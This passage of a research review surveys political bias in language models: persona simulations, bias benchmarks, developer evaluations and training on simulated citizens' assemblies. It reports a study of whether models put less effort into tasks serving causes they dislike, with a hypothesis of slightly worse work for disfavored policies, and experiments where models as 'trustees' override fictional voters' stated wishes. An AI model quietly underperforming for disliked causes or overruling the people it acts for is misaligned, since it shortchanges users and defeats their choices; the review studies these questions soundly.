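Compression can also remove differences between groups, if the traits that set them apart have little effect on the model's answers. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, defined groups by up to four traits, such as age, education, income, religion and political orientation. They picked pairs of groups whose real answers differed widely and had models answer for both. Then they correlated the distance between the real groups with the distance between the simulated ones. A correlation near 1 would mean that the pairs that differed most in reality also differed most in simulation.

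The correlations for six versions of Qwen and Llama ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 on questions about political and social issues, and from −0.30 to 0.09 on moral dilemmas. Groups that disagreed strongly in reality often gave nearly the same answers in simulation.

The low correlations may partly result from how the pairs were selected. Correlations shrink when a sample contains only extreme cases, and these pairs were all far apart. Groups defined by four traits can also have few real members, so some of the largest distances may be due to chance, and no model should reproduce those. The correlations are good evidence that the models don't rank strong disagreements correctly, but a test on all pairs might find higher correlations.

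This fits the exaggerated party gap in the American surveys, because the correlation depends on which differences are larger, not their overall size. A model could double the gap between Democrats and Republicans while erasing the gap between rich and poor Republicans.

Adding more traits to personas didn't help keep them distinct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the distance between personas in the internal activations of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average fell from 14.4 when personas had only an age and a gender to 5.9 when they also had an education, a way of making decisions and a background. Describing the same traits at greater length had no such effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the drop. Instruction tuning may contribute to it, since the distance fell by 59% in the tuned model but by only 35% in its base version.

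Simulated answers often matched human answers poorly when political identity was combined with income. But political identity and gender was among the more reliable pairs for one model, so an evaluator can't assume that a trait will work equally well in every combination.

### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, but in Chile, going from 0 to 0.7 raised the average variance only from 2.8% to 3.1% of the human figure. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also tried showing a small Qwen model its own earlier choices as it answered for each person. Variance rose from 1.6% to 6.6%, but matched agreement fell from 53% to 49%.

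Adding more simulated people also does little to capture the range of real people's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 traits each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. They measured coverage, the share of real respondents whose answers were close to those of at least one simulated person. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 improved coverage only a little. Extra training on role-play reduced it from 47% to 16% for a Llama model and from 64% to 38% for a Qwen model.

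The models that followed their personas most faithfully also produced the most polarized populations. In these models, simulated people assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than 6 standard deviations; psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. But the instructions asked for high and low levels, and real respondents receive no such instruction. Simulated people can also become too alike without splitting into political camps. On moral questions, their answers varied too little, yet political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model.

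Bang and colleagues found that most attempts to add variety make simulated individuals inconsistent. In a Qwen model, a higher temperature, a backstory or a reminder that real people hold mixed views weakened the excessive correlations between issues. But when the same simulated person answered twice, the two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint 15–18% of the time, compared with 8% for real people who answered again ten days later. A campaign that surveyed these simulated people before and after an advertisement would see opinions change even if the advertisement had no effect.

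Their own method gives each persona lasting differences from the rest of its party:

1. The program randomly assigns a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and departures from the party's usual views. A prompt might state that the person is somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share their general politics. People with low engagement get more of these departures, because research on public opinion finds that they follow the party line less closely.
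2. It sharpens the model's answer probabilities, so that a persona gives nearly the same answer each time.
3. It adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, overall or for each party.

The researchers compared methods with each at 90% of human consistency. Their own method had the smallest error in the correlations between answers in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. In the survey used to develop the method, Qwen's error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10, so the method removed about half of the error above that level. Giving personas random hobbies and routines instead of political differences didn't produce the same improvement.

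OpenAI's interface doesn't provide answer probabilities for GPT-6.1-Sol, so the researchers couldn't sharpen them. The method reduced the model's error from 3.91 to 2.47 when they adjusted answers to match overall totals, but raised it from 1.91 to 2.22 when they used totals for each party.

Even where the method works, the variety of opinion it restores comes from random draws and from the researchers' assumptions about how often people disagree with their party. The method can give a simulated Democratic Party a realistic number of members who oppose a carbon tax, but it can't identify which real Democrats oppose one.

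## Whether the elicited position shows in what a model writes and does

A model that picks a carbon tax over school vouchers in 19 runs out of 20 has a clear preference, but most users never ask it to choose. The preference affects them only if it also shows in the model's free answers, in how it treats requests from the left and the right, or in how much effort it puts into a task. A model can show a preference when asked to choose but not in its other work, or the reverse. Similarly, a civil servant may admit to favoring one party's program and still draft both parties' bills with equal care, while a colleague who claims to have no opinion may write warmer briefings for one side.

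### Naming a favorite in open questions

The main evidence for a link comes from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and had them answer in free text instead of choosing a letter. They had already fitted each model's utilities for the possible answers, so they could count how often the model named the one with the highest utility. That share rose with scale and passed 60% in the largest models.

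If a question has five possible answers, random guessing would score 20%, so 60% is a substantial result. But the questions still ask the model what it prefers. Someone who picks the same painting from a list and in conversation has answered one question twice, and may have named the most famous painting both times. The result shows that utilities carry over from one way of asking to another, but not that they affect tasks in which nobody asks for a preference. A model's choice between paintings is also not evidence of its views on policy.

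### Offering a favored policy as a prize

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. The researchers started from the utilities they had fitted for seven models over 136 policy proposals and three sets of lives saved (by religion, country and animal species). They then asked the models to write entries for invented competitions for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

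Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three smaller models judged the two entries in both orders, without seeing the prizes, and decided by majority. There were 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and kind of outcome, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

The researchers used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes to the prompt:

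| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred prize | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none stated | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prize gave no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort gave one in 25. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the prize comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win would bring the 51.2% closer to 50%.

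The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could write better essays, the judges could notice the improvement, and the sentence about the prize did affect the work when the outcome was harmful. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

Policy prizes may be a partial exception. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, which the researchers trace to the policy pairs. Well-liked policies produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize, so the researchers think the models did worse work for policies they disliked. A nationwide abortion ban was among the three lowest-ranked policies for at least five of the seven models, and a border wall with mass deportations was among them for several, so a model might do slightly worse work for a client who says the work will advance a right-wing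 cause. This is a hypothesis, since it rests on one subgroup and no kind of outcome showed a significant trend across all its pairs.

The researchers conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. In online discussion, one critic suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. An essay contest that funds a $2 trillion climate program is hard to believe. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the criticism, because a model trained to avoid harmful requests may back away from such a request without believing anything is at stake.

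Another critic asked whether developers train models so hard for quality that the models' preferences can't affect it. The plea for effort shows that quality could improve, but not that a prize could improve it. Without human writers for comparison, nobody knows how much better people would write for a cause they like. The study also left out the most capable models because of their cost.

The paper describes earlier research by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Political preferences may similarly show more in what a model recommends or declines to write than in the quality of unrelated work.

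### Opinions in the model's own words

Free answers are closer to ordinary use than a choice between A and B, but they have to be classified to yield a position. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 older models 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of social attitudes. They presented every statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a reversed version expressing the opposing view. Each had ten openings, nine of which let the model answer freely. A smaller model then classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

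Their measure is

bias = ½ [(A_R − D_R) − (A_L − D_L)].

Here A_R and D_R are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and A_L and D_L are the same for left-wing statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, and agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias is ½ (−0.2 − 0.4), or −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because its agreement with right-wing statements cancels out its agreement with left-wing ones.

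Faulborn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models leaned left, generally more than base models did. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the survey questions, and the size of the bias often changed with the prompt. This fits Röttger and colleagues' earlier objection to the test's forced-choice format, although forced-choice tests usually find a left lean too.

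To keep the labels accurate, the researchers dropped every free-text answer that the classifier labeled with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the total. Hedged answers are probably the hardest to classify, so the remaining answers may make the models look more opinionated than they were.

Human readers also notice a lean. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Readers' perceptions depend on their own politics as well as on the text, but they are evidence that the lean isn't confined to questionnaires.

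### Taking a side in a story

Models often avoid taking a stance when asked directly for their political views. Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to get around this in *PoliticsBench* with 20 role-play scenarios. In each, the model plays someone caught up in a local dispute, such as the parent of a team captain who thinks a sports rule is unfair but is afraid to speak up. Over four stages, the model reacts to the conflict, weighs its loyalties, states what it won't compromise on as a deadline approaches, and explains what it sacrificed.

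Three judge models scored each reply for commitment, from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance and a promise to act). The average score across eight models was 3.08 for a direct political question and 4.47 over the stages of a role-play. The average was highest, at 4.75, in the stage with a deadline.

Some of this rise comes from the instructions, since a model that has to name something non-negotiable will sound committed. The political direction of the answers is more informative because the prompts didn't specify one. The judges also scored ten values, five associated with liberals and five with conservatives, and combined them into a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The models' average position moved by only 0.6 points between the first stage and the last, so the pressure made their stances firmer without pushing them consistently to either side.

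Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39, on the left. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could be due to chance. Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges a deliberately balanced text, which scored 15.5 on average, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Relative to that text, Grok is about 23 points to the right and Llama, the most left-leaning of the eight, is about 23 to the left.

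Grok was also the rightmost model in the forced choices and questionnaires described earlier, so the order of the models partly carries over between formats. But the tests used different versions of the models, and Khetan and Khetan did not fit utilities to see whether a model's choices predicted its conduct in the stories. They found that wording affected the results more in the later stages, where commitment was high.

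### Unequal treatment without a stated opinion

A model can avoid stating any position and still write more favorably about one side, which Phan and colleagues call *covert political bias*. In their example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered to criticize particular laws, movements and interpretations instead. When given the same request about Christianity, it listed ten ways the religion had done harm. Each answer is defensible on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

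They built 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each pair, they asked models to say how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five forms ranging from a neutral request for evidence to "Don't hold back!" That makes 1,000 pairs of requests per model. GPT-5.5 judged the answers and gave each model two scores:

- *Sentiment consistency* is high when the two answers in a pair use similar framing and rhetoric. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, or writing that one politician "noted" something and another "claimed" it.
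- *Helpfulness consistency* is high when the answers are direct and substantive. The judge scores each answer separately, and the result is the average.

A model needs both scores to be high, because either one can be gamed. A model that hedges everything will give matching answers that don't help anyone. Writing propaganda for whichever side the user names will help both sides, but it may manipulate them in different ways.

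| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

No commercial model treated the two sides alike even half the time by this measure. The ranking of the models is less certain because it depended on the judge. Among the six commercial models that all four judges rated, GPT-5.5 had the best average of the two scores when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and DeepSeek had the best when DeepSeek was the judge. The form of the request also affected scores greatly. Grok 4.1 Fast's sentiment score was 71% when it was told to argue for a view, but 18% when the prompt only used the words "Tell me".

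The name of the second score is misleading. It measures how helpful a model is to both sides combined, so unequal treatment can only show up in the sentiment score. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right gets 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

Even there, two answers can differ for reasons other than bias. One of the pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet. If the medical evidence is weaker for one diet, a careful answer about it may need more caveats. The judge could count those caveats as asymmetric skepticism, one of the 38 techniques, even though they reflect the evidence.

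Phan and colleagues also tested whether an instruction removes the bias. They used the standing instruction Anthropic gives Claude on its website to treat political topics even-handedly. Adding this text raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8%, mainly because Claude committed to less, and lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Training worked better. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", a judge compared the model's answer with a left-slanted and a right-slanted version, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between the two. This reward was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so noncommittal answers received little reward. For the other half, which were requests such as "Tell me how good X is", the training rewarded direct answers.

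Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Part of the helpfulness gain comes from the test using much the same wording as the training. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the slanted examples, and any overall lean in them also carries over into the method. If its right-wing examples are milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them is left of center.

### What the developers measure

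OpenAI and Anthropic both publish free-text evaluations of political bias that aim to measure a model's behavior rather than its preferences.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass Test cover only a narrow part of everyday use. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Answers scored higher if they dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without good reason.

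Among the older models, o3 had the highest bias score, 0.138, followed by GPT-4o with 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and liberal ones reduced the models' objectivity more than conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If only one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that 10% of the political ones showed signs of bias.

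Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as essays for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

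Each company used its own model as the main judge, which raises suspicion of bias. Anthropic checked for this and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of a sample of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive answer, while Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Anthropic also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it says such instructions can noticeably affect the scores.

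The evaluations also treat caveats differently. If a user asks for an essay in favor of gun control and the model adds the case against it, Anthropic counts this as acknowledging an opposing view. OpenAI doesn't treat one-sided coverage as bias when the user asked for one side. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge gives an answer a lower score if it presents both sides without resolving them. The same change to a model could therefore improve its result on one of these tests and worsen it on another.

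A forced-choice map measures something different from both companies' tests. A model that never volunteers an opinion and writes equally strong essays for and against an abortion ban should do very well on those tests. But if a researcher makes it choose between the ban and existing law, it may pick existing law every time, and the map will then place it on the left. OpenAI would count it as bias if the model stated that preference unprompted, whereas the map requires the model to reveal it.

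Phan and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the same models, including Anthropic's even-handedness questions:

| Model | Position on the map of simulated politicians | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 | 82% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | 90% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | 90% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | −5.0 | 98% | 61.5% |
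| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | 53% | 25.2% |

A strong lean in forced choices does not appear to lead to unequal treatment, since the models nearest the map's zero point are not the most even-handed. Grok 4.3 is closest to zero but has the lowest even-handedness score. GPT-5.5 is eight points from zero, and its scores are about the same as Claude's. Claude and the trained Qwen share a position on the map but are 22 points apart on sentiment consistency.

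Claude's and GPT-5.5's scores also depend heavily on what counts as equal treatment. Both get 90% on Anthropic's questions but under 40% on sentiment consistency. A model can comply equally with two requests and write essays of equal length and detail, but fill one with qualifications. The list of 38 techniques is designed to detect this difference.

Five rows are too few to estimate a relationship. A more basic problem is that the map shows whether a model leans left or right, while the other two scores measure only how unequally it treats the two sides. Grok's low scores could mean that it favors the right, in line with its forced choices, or that it favors the left on some topics and the right on others. If the judges recorded which side was treated better in each pair, the researchers could check whether it was the side whose policies the model had chosen.

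## Training a model on the choices of simulated citizens

A developer who dislikes a model's political position can try to change it by training the model on someone else's choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this with the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, organizers select ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members study an issue, discuss it and recommend a policy. In the simulation, a language model played the members.

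### From census records to training targets

The experiment used 12,746 pairs drawn from a list of 373 outcomes. For each pair, the researchers took these steps:

1. They sampled six people from the 2023 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the Census Bureau, along with their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state.
2. They assigned each person a party, Democrat or Republican with equal probability, since the survey doesn't record one.
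3. They told Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to answer as each person, and counted the answer as that person's vote.
4. They used the share of the six votes that went to the first outcome as the training target, p.

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 10,196 of the pairs and kept the other 2,550 for testing. For a question with answers A and B, the loss that training tries to reduce is

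L = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the small model gives to the two answers. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many citizens chose, and lowest when its probabilities equal the vote shares. If four of the six citizens choose A, the loss is 0.64 when the model gives A a probability of 67%, but 1.03 when it gives A 95%. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the split as well as the winner. A second term penalizes changes to the model's internal activations on general instruction data, so that it keeps its other abilities.

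### What the small model learned

The small model agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of the test pairs before training and 90.6% afterwards. Its position on the map of simulated politicians also changed, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as a visible reduction in political bias.

The target was simulated, so the gain shows that the small model learned how Llama 3.3 70B answers when it is asked to respond as Americans would. No Americans voted, so the gain isn't evidence that the small model represents the public.

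The test is also easier than it looks, because each outcome appears in about 55 training pairs on average. Most test questions are therefore new pairings of familiar outcomes, and a model can answer them by learning one ranking. Holding out whole outcomes would be a stricter test. The movement on the map would be better evidence of generalization if the 150 policies used to make it were not among the 373 outcomes, but *Utility Engineering* doesn't specify whether they were.

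Some of the gain may come from the small model learning Llama 3.3 70B's own preferences, which probably influence the larger model's answers in every role, rather than those of the simulated citizens. To check, a researcher could train a second copy of the small model on Llama 3.3 70B's answers without any personas. If that copy agreed with the simulated majority almost as often, the census profiles would have contributed little.

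Training also slightly weakened the link between the model's choices and its answers to open questions. In those answers, it named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. The researchers consider the link mostly preserved, though it was weak to begin with.

### How the design shapes the target

Drawing simulated citizens evenly from the two parties makes the model likely to move toward the center, whatever the public thinks. Suppose every simulated Democrat picks the left-wing policy in a pair and every simulated Republican picks the right-wing one. The expected target for each such pair is then 0.5. A model that learns to split its answers evenly will assign equal utilities to left-wing and right-wing policies and end up near the middle of the map.

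With six votes per pair, the standard error of a vote share is √(p(1 − p)/6), which reaches 0.20 when opinion is evenly divided. If 60% of the simulated population prefers one outcome, six random voters give it a majority 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and favor the other outcome 18% of the time. Much of this noise cancels out in training, because each outcome collects about 330 votes across its pairs. The noise matters more in testing, where the vote on a close pair can easily produce a tie or the wrong majority.

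Part of the noise comes from the party draw, which gives one party at least five of the six seats on 22% of questions. Reserving three seats for each party would remove this problem with no downside.

The simulated citizens include no independents, though this may not change the totals much. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favor a carbon tax, an even mix of the two gives 50% support. Adding independents as a quarter of the public, with 60% in favor, raises that to 52.5%. The error is larger on issues where independents disagree with both parties. If 40% of each party but 80% of independents favor a proposal, leaving out the independents turns an even split into a 60–40 defeat.

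Each simulated citizen's party is unrelated to the rest of their profile, so the assembly doesn't reproduce how party combines with other traits. Mazeika and colleagues say that real census profiles make the assembly demographically representative, but this holds only for the traits in the census records. Suppose a country is divided evenly between the parties, and an ethnic group makes up 12% of adults, with 85% of its members Democrats. The group is then 3.6% of real Republicans but 12% of simulated ones. The overall vote could still be right if ethnicity and party influenced opinion separately. It would be wrong if ethnicity mattered more in one party than in the other, or if Llama was poor at predicting the views of people with an unusual combination of traits.

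The prompt tells Democrats "do not assume far left ideologies" and Republicans "do not assume moderate ideologies". Both instructions push the simulated citizens to the right, moving Democrats toward the center and Republicans away from it. Suppose that without these instructions the Democrats would average −8 on a left-right scale and the Republicans +6, for an overall average of −1. If the instructions move both parties two points to the right, the overall average becomes +1.

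The researchers may have wanted to correct a tendency of Llama to portray Republicans as too mild. It is uncertain whether this needed correcting, since Pew's digital twins were more loyal to President Trump than real Republicans are. Running the simulation again without the two sentences, or with the warnings swapped, would show how much they matter, but only real people's votes could show which version is most accurate.

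The same prompt tells citizens to take into account "personal biases and beliefs consistent with your profile", which encourages the model to answer as a typical member of each group. That could add to the compression found in other simulations.

### What real citizens would add

Each simulated citizen votes alone, without hearing any arguments, and every question gets a new group of six. This is closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes real assemblies that meet over several weekends, sometimes for as long as nine months, with access to good information. The members come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they propose. They can also explain their recommendations and answer critics, whereas the simulation produces only a vote share.

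Real assemblies have weaknesses too. Only about 8–13% of the people invited accept, members may conform to the group, and the organizers usually set the question. But an assembly might reject two bad options or attach conditions to one, whereas the simulated citizens could only pick A or B.

A developer could try to fill the gap by having the simulated citizens talk to one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a real event. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 simulated participants for each of six models, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The simulated participants read summaries of both sides' arguments and then discussed the question in groups of six. The table gives the share who wanted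 construction to resume, among those who took a side:

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it. The discussion had little effect on this result. When participants could see only their own earlier contributions, the final shares were within nine percentage points of those after a full discussion. In a separate test, 81–93% of participants changed sides when shown an opposing argument labeled as their own previous statement. In every model, fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source.

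The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators. But that difference wouldn't explain why most models were wrong before the discussion began.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a related problem in groups of five models that discussed 12 topics real assemblies had considered. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as respect and justification. But the models' opinions started only about a third as far apart as people's and moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together.

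The main experiment gave the models no personas, so their similarity is not surprising. A pilot of 60 discussions is more relevant to the simulated assembly, because it assigned viewpoints based on real participants' answers. This made the groups more varied than human ones. Flechtner then checked whether discussion brought members' reasons and policy preferences into line, using a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of members, it compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their preferences are:

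DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

If two people's reasons correlate at 0.6 and their preferences at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index is 0.2. They can disagree completely about policy and still score 1 if they disagree just as much about the reasons. The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies but showed no reliable change in the pilot. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it suggests that assigning simulated citizens different opinions isn't enough to make them deliberate as people do.

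### Repeating preferences or judging interests

Even if a simulation were accurate, researchers would still have to choose between asking its citizens what they want now and having a model judge what would serve them. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a *delegate*, and one who relies on independent judgment a *trustee*. Mazeika and colleagues took the delegate approach by asking their simulated citizens what they preferred.

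In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the roles of delegate and trustee. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters, and four models voted on policies on behalf of each voter. Ten policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five had strong expert support, such as water fluoridation. Each policy also had a version stating the opposite view.

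As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes or no result would be for that person, from 0 to 100. In one version of the trustee role, they gave separate scores for the short and long term, which the researchers combined as

U = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score,

where w is the weight on the long term. The vote went to the option with the higher U. (Another version used six scores covering 30 years.)

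One biography describes Maria, a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her political views. As her trustee, it scored the outcome of a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the outcome of a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The trustee's vote therefore changes to yes when the long term gets more than half the weight.

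This table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's own default vote, averaged over the models:

| Voters | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. The models' default votes were mostly liberal, so in the trustee role they mainly overruled Republicans. That alone doesn't prove bias, because a low-income Republican might benefit from a public pension. But the biographies are fictional, so nobody could ask these voters whether the models' votes served their interests.

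On policies with expert consensus, the trustee role usually moved votes toward the experts. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trustees, with loss of autonomy and bias on contested issues as the drawbacks. However, the models' default votes already matched the experts' on almost all of these policies, so a move toward the experts was nearly always a move toward the default too. The experiment therefore can't show that the trustees used better judgment. Testing policies on which a model's default contradicts the experts would separate the two explanations.

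The trustee scores were also unstable in the smallest GPT model, GPT-4o mini. It voted to raise the minimum wage on behalf of 99% of the voters, but it also voted to keep the wage at its current level or lower it on behalf of 61%. It therefore supported both a policy and its opposite for many of the same fictional people, apparently because it tended to rate passing a proposal above rejecting it.

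Members of a real assembly can change their minds after learning more, so the assembly's decision may differ from what they first wanted without a model having to decide what is good for them.

### Can a simulated assembly lend legitimacy?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model will acquire values during training, including political biases and unequal valuations of human lives, whether or not anyone chooses them. On this view, refusing to choose a target is no safer than choosing one. They consider a citizens' assembly a reasonable target because random selection is meant to represent the population and limit polarization. They call their training method preliminary and hope for better simulations. The method would also work with votes from real people.

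Revel and Pénigaud cite this experiment among proposals that borrow the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies to align AI. They accept that AI can help people explore public opinion, but object to treating its account of what the public wants as a binding decision. They argue that people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand, and that a language model can't be held responsible for its decisions. Citizens might also defer to a system they believe is wiser, and stop judging for themselves.

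These objections apply only partly to training a chatbot, because its users can ignore its answers. They become more serious if the model gives political advice to millions of people or makes decisions for a government. They also apply more strongly to a simulated assembly than to the systems Revel and Pénigaud mainly discuss. Those systems start from opinions that real people have written, and those people can at least complain if a summary misrepresents them.

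Other critics also distinguish between helping citizens and replacing them. Flechtner accepts language models as tools for human deliberation but not as independent participants in it. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) recommends using models to summarize and translate public contributions and leaving decisions to accountable people.

Lower cost is a weaker argument for simulation here than it seems. The experiment used 76,476 votes, which a hundred real people could supply by answering about 765 questions each. At 15 seconds per question, that would take each person a little over three hours. They wouldn't have time to deliberate, but the simulated citizens didn't deliberate either.
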